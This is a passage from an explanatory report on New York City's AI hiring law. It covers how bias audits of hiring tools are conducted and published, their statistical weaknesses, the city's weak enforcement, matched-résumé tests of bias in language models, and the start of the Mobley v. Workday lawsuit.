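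For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, as the law came into force. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims, but several complained that its scope was too open to interpretation. Two employers can buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies, because that depends on how their staff use the model. Applicants have no formal way to challenge the employer's conclusion. Auditors often had to begin by persuading a client that an audit was worth the money.

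An employer can also publish an audit without conceding that the law covers its tool. In *Independent bias audit* (2026), the accounting firm PwC publishes an audit completed on 21 May 2026 but reserves the right to argue that its tool isn't covered. The firm pays for the audit and is protected if the city disagrees.

The penalty for a first violation is at most $500, and each later one costs $500 to $1,500. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets the amounts at $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 for each one after that, so thirty days of unaudited use could cost about $43,700. An employer's risk also depends on how likely the city is to find out. The state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s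 AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), however, the law firm WilmerHale expects the department to become more aggressive in general.

### Choosing an independent auditor

The rule defines an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The auditor must never have been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no qualification.

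The client may still pay the auditor's fee, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what independence means in that case. Their work included organizing clients' data before an audit, carrying out the audit, advising on how to reduce bias, and certifying that another firm had done an audit properly. Several did more than one of these. One auditor said he needed to work closely with clients on their data to audit them well. Others thought an auditor should never give advice, and some of them refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two interviewees pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

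The auditor has to decide where helping a client ends and developing the tool begins. Showing an employer how to record applicants' sex and race seems harmless, but recommending a change to the model and then testing the result does not. The rule doesn't specify how much advice is too much. The interviewers also heard of employers using a different department of their own company as the "independent" auditor. The rule is clearer about this practice, because those auditors plainly had an employment relationship with the employer.

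Competition for clients makes this harder. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion. They see little to stop auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and they think a firm that voluntarily adopts strict independence rules takes a business risk. All six authors worked for BABL AI, an Iowa City firm that sells these audits, so they know the market well but would also benefit if regulators forced their competitors to be stricter.

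### Getting the data

An audit must normally use historical data, which are records from the tool's real use. The law puts this duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records. The original plan was to make vendors responsible for the audits, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report to the interview study. One auditor described the vendor as "our only adversarial or third party" and said his team had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Other auditors found that non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors blocked access.

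Some clients also handed over little data at first and gave full access only when the early results indicated a problem. One auditor compared his clients' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial, when they insisted that they must have sent the wrong data. Another auditor's clients didn't collect data on ethnicity or sex because it was sensitive, and so concluded that their tools could not be biased.

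The department's guidance forbids auditors from filling such gaps by inferring applicants' sex or race. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that people still did this, often from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of the US population is. The auditor must report how many people she left out because their sex or race was unknown, but the rule sets no limit on that number, so an audit can comply even if it leaves out most applicants.

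An employer with few records can combine them with those of other employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on an audit of combined records only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. If there is still too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use. An employer with three years of adequate records may not use test data. The department has set no standard for statistical significance or for the quality of test data, so the auditor decides both. She must explain in the published summary why she used test data and where it came from.

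The auditor also has to decide which historical records to include. The guidance allows an audit to cover only certain periods or regions, provided the summary explains why. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though he added that he would never do it. As with the choice of measure, it helps to choose the period and the jobs before seeing any results.

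### Calculating the ratios

When a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for all 14 combinations of the two. The law does not require these calculations for age or disability.

One of the department's examples is a résumé filter used on 2,571 applicants whose sex and race are known. Only one impact ratio is below 0.8. The filter selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

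The rule lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. If she leaves them out, she must explain why and still publish their number and selection rate. She has a good statistical reason to leave them out, because a ratio based on 17 people is unreliable, but doing so would also remove the only ratio in the table that looks bad. An auditor who leaves out every group below 2%, whatever its ratio, is easier to trust than one who decides group by group.

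The option to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data doesn't help when there are few applicants. The "culture fit" example has only 168 applicants, so a group of four is 2.4% of the data and can't be left out. Three of the four Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander men score above the median, which gives that group the joint highest rate of any combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The ratio of 0.33 for Asian women is based on 3 out of 12 scoring above the median.

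The rule adds to the problem by comparing every group with whichever group did best, which the auditor learns only from the results. With 14 combinations, a small group can easily come first by chance, and this lowers every other group's ratio. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed objected that analysts had traditionally chosen the protected group before looking at the data. He thought the city's method destroyed the test's statistical validity.

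### Scores and the median

For tools that score applicants, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio from scoring rates instead of selection rates.

The weakness of this method is that few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

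| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median | 50 | 50 | 50% / 50% = 1.00 |
| Interviewed (top 20) | 16 | 4 | 4% / 16% = 0.25 |

The employer would publish a ratio of 1.00, although people in group A were four times as likely to get an interview.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) explain in *Local Law 144* how this can happen. They consider two groups whose scores have the same average, 50, but different spreads. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 6 in one group and 14 in the other, half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio at the median is 1. But a cut-off of 64 would pass about 16% of the group with the wider spread and only 1% of the other. A cut-off of 36 would favour the group with the narrower spread, passing 99% of it and 84% of the other.

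The researchers, who worked for the company Holistic AI, also tested the method on real data. A recruitment company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. It supplied scores for 77,460 candidates, along with their sex and ethnicity, which allowed 20 comparisons. In 16 of them, the ratio fell on the same side of the 0.8 threshold whether the researchers used the median or the company's cut-off. In three others, the ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median. On one model, for example, candidates with two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the remaining case, the ratio for Asian candidates was just under 0.80 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off.

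The median was therefore a fair guide for this company most of the time, but it is likely to be a poorer guide for an employer that interviews only the top tenth. Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements: the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, and the proportion of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. These can disagree. For candidates with two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83, which looks acceptable, but the ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of cut-offs. If the employer uses a known cut-off, the researchers recommend measuring bias there instead.

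An auditor is free to do this, because the city's calculations are only a minimum. She would have to ask the client what cutoff score it uses and whether the cutoff changes from job to job, then report a second ratio that the client may not like. The department's first draft of the method compared groups' average scores, which missed even more than the median method did in Filippi and colleagues' tests. The department then switched to the median, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the switch caused delays and extra work.

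### Publishing the summary and notifying candidates

The employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website, or link to it from there, before it uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size, rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

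The employer must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. It can tell them in the job advert, by post or by email, or put a general notice on its website. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for any job it advertises later, so a candidate who never visits the page may not know. The Council's law requires the notice to let candidates request "an alternative selection process", but the department's rule does not require employers to provide one. The employer must also publish what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long it keeps them, or supply this information within 30 days of a written request.

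Each audit is valid for one year. An employer that started with test data may have enough real records by then, so whoever arranges the next audit has to decide again which data to use.

### BABL AI's wider audit

BABL AI's audits cover governance and risk assessment as well as the required calculations. Lam and colleagues argue that impact ratios depend on many decisions by the client, such as which data to use and what counts as a good outcome, so an auditor has to examine how the client made those decisions.

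BABL AI usually has the client test the tool and submit evidence against a published list of criteria. Its auditors study the documents, interview staff, check samples of the data and may watch the client repeat a calculation. They then give an opinion on each criterion. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors judge tests more impartially when they didn't run them, and that this approach is cheaper for companies with their own testing teams. They acknowledge that having auditors test the tool directly may protect better against rubber-stamping. In the city's own examples, the auditor receives the data and does the calculations.

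For the governance section, the client has to name a person or committee accountable for disparate impact, show that they have real influence over changes to the product, and prove that they were doing the job before the audit began. For the risk assessment, the client lists what could go wrong, who would be harmed, how severe and likely the harm is, and what it has done about it. The risk assessment can change how the auditors view the figures. Lam and colleagues imagine a client who finds that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, which an auditor who only did the required calculations might never learn. The auditor who learns this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who can then ask whether the client's measure accounts for it.

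BABL AI also gives each section a pass or fail, which the law doesn't require. A tool with an impact ratio below 0.8 can still pass if the client provides a justification, which BABL AI defines as a compelling reason with "normative force", as opposed to one that merely explains the result. Suppose fewer women than men pass a screening tool because fewer of them hold a particular certificate. That explains the ratio, but it would justify it only if the job required the certificate. The auditor makes an ethical judgement when she decides which kind of reason the client has given, and the client is paying her firm.

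### The audit of Eightfold's AI Interviewer

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to employers. Its AI Interviewer uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write questions for a job and ask them aloud. The software transcribes the candidate's answers, and a second model rates the transcript from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria. Hiring managers see only the average. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026), dated 29 June, covers tests that Eightfold ran in May. The summary assumes, without deciding, that the law covers AI Interviewer.

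| Comparison | Data | Candidates | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Real interviews, sex stated by candidates | 1,645 | 0.990 |
| Race and ethnicity | Synthetic interviews | 1,666 | 0.963 |
| Sex and race combined | Synthetic interviews | 1,666 | 0.939 |
| Age (over or under 40) | Real interviews, age inferred | 2,880 | 0.902 |

All the ratios were above 0.8, and AI Interviewer passed all three sections. Eightfold's legal department was the accountable party, supported by a working group that included the company's chief AI compliance officer, engineers and product staff. BABL AI accepted three kinds of evidence of the risk assessment: screenshots of a risk register, minutes of meetings and testimony from the staff who maintained the register.

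The comparison by sex is the most informative of the required tests because it uses real interviews from 2025. But it leaves out 1,235 of the 2,880 candidates, or 43%, because their sex was unknown. The city bans inferred data in the required audit, but the age comparison was voluntary, so the ban probably didn't apply to it.

Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it had a language model play the candidates. The model took on 12 personas, such as "competent", "anxious" and "evasive", and used names that another model had generated for each racial group. Nothing else about the candidates indicated their race, so the test shows at most whether AI Interviewer reacts to names. It can't show whether the transcription software makes more mistakes with some accents, or whether the scoring model gives higher scores to the way some groups tend to describe their experience. BABL AI's lead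 auditor highlighted the synthetic data in the report's opening letter and warned that real interviews might give different results, but the firm did not change its opinion because of this.

The scoring rates also look odd, because about 73% of the 2,880 real candidates count as high scorers, although no more than half of any sample can score above its median. The audit counted everyone "at or above" the median, while the city's rule counts only those "above" it. More than a fifth of the candidates must therefore have scored exactly the median. The published tables don't break down this group by sex, so readers can't calculate the ratio by the city's definition. It might be close to 0.990 or well below it.

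Eightfold says in *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) that the product "passed". It also clearly labels the synthetic results and explains that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. Under BABL AI's method, the pass is an opinion that Eightfold tested its product and managed the risks in line with the criteria.

BABL AI has audited Eightfold's matching software repeatedly. The data storage company NetApp has posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), which covers Eightfold's match scoring, and the trading firm Jump Trading has posted a later audit by BABL AI (2025) of Eightfold's Matching Model. According to Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the same model passed again in March 2026, and BABL AI's fees are fixed and unrelated to its opinion. Fixed fees mean that BABL AI earns nothing extra from a favourable opinion, but it still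 has an interest in being hired again the following year.

Before relying on the AI Interviewer report, an employer has to compare how the product was tested with how the company will use it. Eightfold tested its most common job descriptions with the default questions and scoring criteria, all of which customers can change. Under the city's rule, an employer using the tool for the first time can rely on the audit. An employer that already uses it can do so only if it contributed its own records, and if those records include enough data on race, it can't rely on the synthetic candidates. The rule doesn't define when changes to the questions or scoring make it a different tool, so the employer has to decide whether the audit still applies.

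## New York City's hiring law: what the published audits and the enforcement record show

New York City has no public register of the bias audits that its hiring law requires. Each employer posts a summary on its own website, so two teams of researchers had to search those websites one by one to study how the law is working. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, has also examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

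### Searching for the audits

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as job seekers would. The researchers had trained them to look for audit summaries and for the notices that tell candidates about a tool (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. Across 391 employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

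Students often ran out of time after clicking through nearly 20 pages. Fewer than a third of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits. Some employers put their audits in a page footer or a careers FAQ, and others mixed them with privacy notices and diversity statements. An ordinary applicant, who doesn't know the audits exist, is unlikely to find one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer in *Auditing the Audits*. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. Starting in July 2023, the team spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, where one audit often led to several others. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies.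 One report disappeared before they had saved it properly, so they had to drop it.

They found 44 reports published by early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job type as one audit. Employers and vendors had posted the reports, and 11 auditing firms had carried out the audits. No audit dealt only with promotion, although the law covers that too.

The team found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track job applications, according to an industry report that Gerchick and colleagues cite. The number of missing audits is probably smaller than the gap between these figures, because some of this software only stores and sorts applications, and some of the companies may not use it for jobs in New York City. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of them should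 have published an audit.

### What a missing audit means

When an employer hasn't posted an audit, its careers page doesn't show whether it is breaking the law. Suppose two banks use the same software to score applicants, and neither has posted an audit. The first gives the score less weight than the interview, so the law doesn't apply. The second relies on the score alone and has never hired an auditor, so it is breaking the law.

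Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit results or notice and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it does not apply. They list seven possible reasons. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have paid for an audit without publishing the results, notified candidates by email, or posted the documents somewhere hard to find. Some of these are lawful and some are not. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate what share of employers break the law.

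The team also emailed employers, and 26 replied, 23 of whom said the law did not apply to them. Two of the others supplied an audit that the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, because of the law.

The person who decides whether the law applies to a company, usually a lawyer or compliance officer, has good reasons to decide that it doesn't. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum cost of ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Several auditors told the researchers' colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories before the students began their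 search. It may have stopped using the tool, but it didn't answer when the researchers asked.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. Researchers would then no longer have to search for them. These changes would end null compliance only if employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them also had to file their reasons.

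### What the published audits report

In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected more audits and found that 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit can contain 23 ratios, so many audits can have a low ratio even when few ratios are low overall, which helps reconcile the two results.

All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Chance probably explains some of these, since many of the groups are tiny. The published audits are unlikely to be typical, because employers with bad results have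 the most reason to keep them private.

More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's formula because it compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. The auditors had used a different group for the comparison. One auditor seems to have ruled out any comparison group that made up less than 2% of the applicants. That is a sensible precaution, but it departs from the rule and makes it hard to compare ratios from different auditors.

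About three quarters of the reports used records from actual use of the tool. When employers may have combined their records, the reports seldom show how much each employer contributed. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical figures in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all covering HireVue tools and audited by DCI Consulting Group. A plausible explanation is that the employers' records were combined. Because employers set their own cutoffs for the same tool, a report based on combined records would not show a JetBlue applicant how the tool affects JetBlue's applicants.

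A further 16% of reports used test data, and in 9% the researchers could not identify the type of data. In some audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores come from the same distribution for every group, so the ratios tend to be close to 1 however biased the tool is. Another test data set gave every group the same selection rate. The city sets no standard for test data, so it is up to the auditor to reject data like these.

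Some companies nonetheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently left out the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, used a dashboard with green, yellow and red ratings and rated every result green. Gerchick and colleagues also criticise BABL AI for declaring that tools have "passed" even when most applicants' sex or race is unknown, citing its audits of Eightfold's Matching Model. They found no published audit in which BABL AI had failed a tool, though a client might well not publish a failed audit.

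### The effect of missing data

The largest problem in the published audits is that many applicants decline to give their sex or race. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out for this reason, but not how many of those applicants the tool selected.

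Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 72 of 200 women. The selection rates are 40% and 36%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not report their sex, and the tool selected 20 of them. The impact ratio for all 500 applicants depends on how many women were among those 20 and among the 80 who were not selected.

| The 100 applicants who gave no sex | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
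|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the city's method | 72/200 = 36% | 80/200 = 40% | 0.90 |
| 50 women and 50 men, with 10 of each selected | 82/250 = 33% | 90/250 = 36% | 0.91 |
| All women | 92/300 = 31% | 80/200 = 40% | 0.77 |
| 80 women, none selected, and 20 men, all selected | 72/280 = 26% | 100/220 = 45% | 0.57 |

If all 100 were women, the ratio would be 0.77, and a tool that seemed comfortably above four-fifths would fall below it. The last row shows a case that would rarely occur. If the tool selected a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men among the people who didn't state their sex, about 90 of the 100 would have to be women before the ratio fell below 0.8. An auditor who knows this can judge how much the missing data matters, and might ask, for instance, whether the employer put the question about sex where women were more likely to skip it.

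Readers of a published audit usually can't do this calculation, because they don't know that the tool selected 20 of the 100 applicants who gave no details. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated the widest possible range for a group's selection rate. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and u applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate must be between s/(n + u) and (s + u)/(n + u). Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. For the women in the example, the range is 72/300 to 172/300, or 24% to 57%. Dividing by the men's 40% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.43.

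The researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing details. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if the applicants with missing details had all come from one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That assumption may be too generous, because people who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to answer. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, even a few missing answers make the published ratio almost meaningless.

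Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of applicants who gave no details, along with a range for each ratio. The city's rule already allows this. The extra work would take an auditor a few minutes, but she would have to persuade her client to publish a number that looks worse than the one the law requires.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper has summarised it, as have Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

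The department relied mainly on complaints. To test how complaints were handled, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, and reported problems with hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. One caller was sent back to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt. The department had not looked into why it received so few complaints.

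The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department might have had an answer to some of these, but it is hard to believe that there was only one problem among 32 companies. The law also requires employers to post the date they began using a tool, and Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date for 86% of the audits they collected. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

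The way the department's staff did the reviews is part of the explanation. They had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but DLA Piper reports that they used neither. Someone without statistical training can check whether a table of ratios exists, but deciding whether test data were good enough or whether an auditor was independent takes expertise and a willingness to challenge the company.

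The department took the 32 names from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had published. It therefore checked only employers that had posted an audit and could not have found any that had ignored the law altogether. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it. The leads that the Comptroller's staff tried included discrimination cases and consumer complaints at federal agencies, which sometimes name the vendor or employer behind a hiring tool.

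The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, a system for tracking each complaint, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and more help from the technology office. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It declined to research the low number of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. The changes should help the department handle complaints more competently, but it would still be unlikely to contact an employer that posts nothing if no applicants complain.

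### Enforcement under the new leadership

Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026. He previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The law firm WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations. Levine has named algorithmic decisions as a priority, and WilmerHale advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now.

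In a speech shortly before the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI, in October 2026, Levine said the city would concentrate on enforcing the laws it already has, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The new division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. But that case was about pay, and the division's leader describes its purpose as strengthening wage enforcement. The department clearly has more capacity to enforce the hiring law than it did during the Comptroller's audit, but its record so far gives employers little idea of how it would treat a poor audit or an employer's claim that its tool falls outside the law.

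Auditors have worked with the same rule from the start. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, on the city's rules website, lists its effective date as 5 July 2023. The Council has since passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The study does not add to what auditors must test today, though it may lead to stricter requirements later.

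### The case for the law

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation. The law doesn't cover employers that treat software scores as one factor among several, so if most do, a few dozen published reports may be close to the number the law requires. But the department was in a poor position to know, because most of the test complaints never reached it and it had not looked for violations among employers that published nothing.

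A better defence of the law is that companies rarely published such information before it. Gerchick and colleagues could analyse 116 audits and put the figures in a public database only because the law had forced employers to release them. The law also created paying work for auditors, who have since learned through that work which parts of the method cause trouble. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the auditing firm Eticas, treat the law's tests as a minimum. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they set out lessons for other cities and states that want to write similar laws.

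The law may also have effects that do not appear in published audits. The company that stopped using automated tools for New York jobs is one example. An employer might also change vendors after a bad audit result, which would benefit applicants even if the employer never posted the audit. But Wright and colleagues point out that researchers know too little about who uses these tools to tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it.

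### Testing a tool with matched résumés

Even complete and accurate impact ratios cannot show why a tool selects fewer people from one group. The tool might be reacting to applicants' names, or the groups might differ in experience or have applied for different jobs. A tester can check whether the tool reacts to names by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

Economists have long used this method on human recruiters. In one experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that applicants with distinctively White names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back from the same employer than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the method to 14 large language models.

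The researchers used 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should go forward to a phone interview. They turned off the random variation in the models' answers so that it could not cause a difference within a pair.

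A pair shows a preference only when the two candidates got different answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, this happened in 1,396 pairs. Only the White candidate advanced in 953 of them, and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the names had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs would have split roughly in half, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

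Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are weak enough that they could be flukes, given how many models the researchers tested. On sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the other 12 models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they trained later models to avoid discrimination, but they did not test this. An auditor who looked only for bias against Black applicants or women would have missed most of the gaps in this study.

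The size of these gaps is another reason an auditor might want to run this test as well as the city's. If a tool advances 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, which the four-fifths rule would not flag. Matched pairs can show that the name alone caused the difference. Because the tester assigns the names, no data is missing, and an employer can run the test before using the tool on real applicants.

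Matched-résumé tests can also miss bias. Suppose a tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment, and women have more such gaps. Both résumés in a matched pair have the same gaps, so the test would find nothing, but the selection rates of real applicants would show the harm to women. An auditor who can afford both tests should run both.

She would also have to test the tool as the employer uses it. Gao and colleagues gave the models a short instruction and little more about each job than the employer, title and location, whereas a commercial product adds its own instructions and scoring criteria, which can greatly affect the results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details. Interview rates then differed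 by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Results also depend on the model. Among OpenAI's models, the gap between White and Black names went from 2.1 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black names in 2024, and had almost disappeared in a 2026 model. An audit is legally valid for a year, but it can become useless sooner if the vendor switches models.

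The auditor then has to decide which of the tool's outputs to test. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%. Besides changing the name, the researchers had added descriptions such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When they used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert. Most models in Gao and colleagues' study, however, favoured women when choosing whom to interview, so an employer that uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest their pay needs a separate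 test for each.

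## Workday: bias testing inside a lawsuit

New York City's law requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit. Where no such law applies, a company can usually keep its test results private until somebody sues, and then a judge may have to decide who can read them. Job applicants suing Workday, which sells human resources software, asked a federal court in San Francisco to order the company to hand over its bias test results. The court refused in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had controlled the testing.

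### Why the defendant is a software vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and experience in IT support and customer service. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday, and that none of them hired him. According to Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), he submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that software made the decision. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that he complained to the EEOC in June 2021. He sued Workday in February 2023.

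The lawsuit now concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills listed in a job advert and in an application, then reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acquired the other two, Spotlight and Fetch, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight also rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests people recruiters might contact about an opening. Each employer decides whether to switch the tools on.

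Mobley could have sued the employers, but each of them rejected him for only a few jobs, and he had no way of knowing which tools each one used. He claims that the same software put him at a disadvantage everywhere. But US discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, and Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit on 19 January 2024 because Mobley hadn't alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer, but she allowed him to try again.

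In July 2024 Lin accepted a different argument. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject and whom to interview, and she held that Workday can be liable as its customers' agent if they delegate that task to its software. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged that Workday intended to discriminate. His disparate impact claims survived, and to win them he needs evidence of how the tools treat different groups.

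### The rulings up to late 2026

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. So far, the court has ruled on which claims can continue, who can join them and what evidence each side must hand over. When a judge rules on a motion to dismiss, she assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

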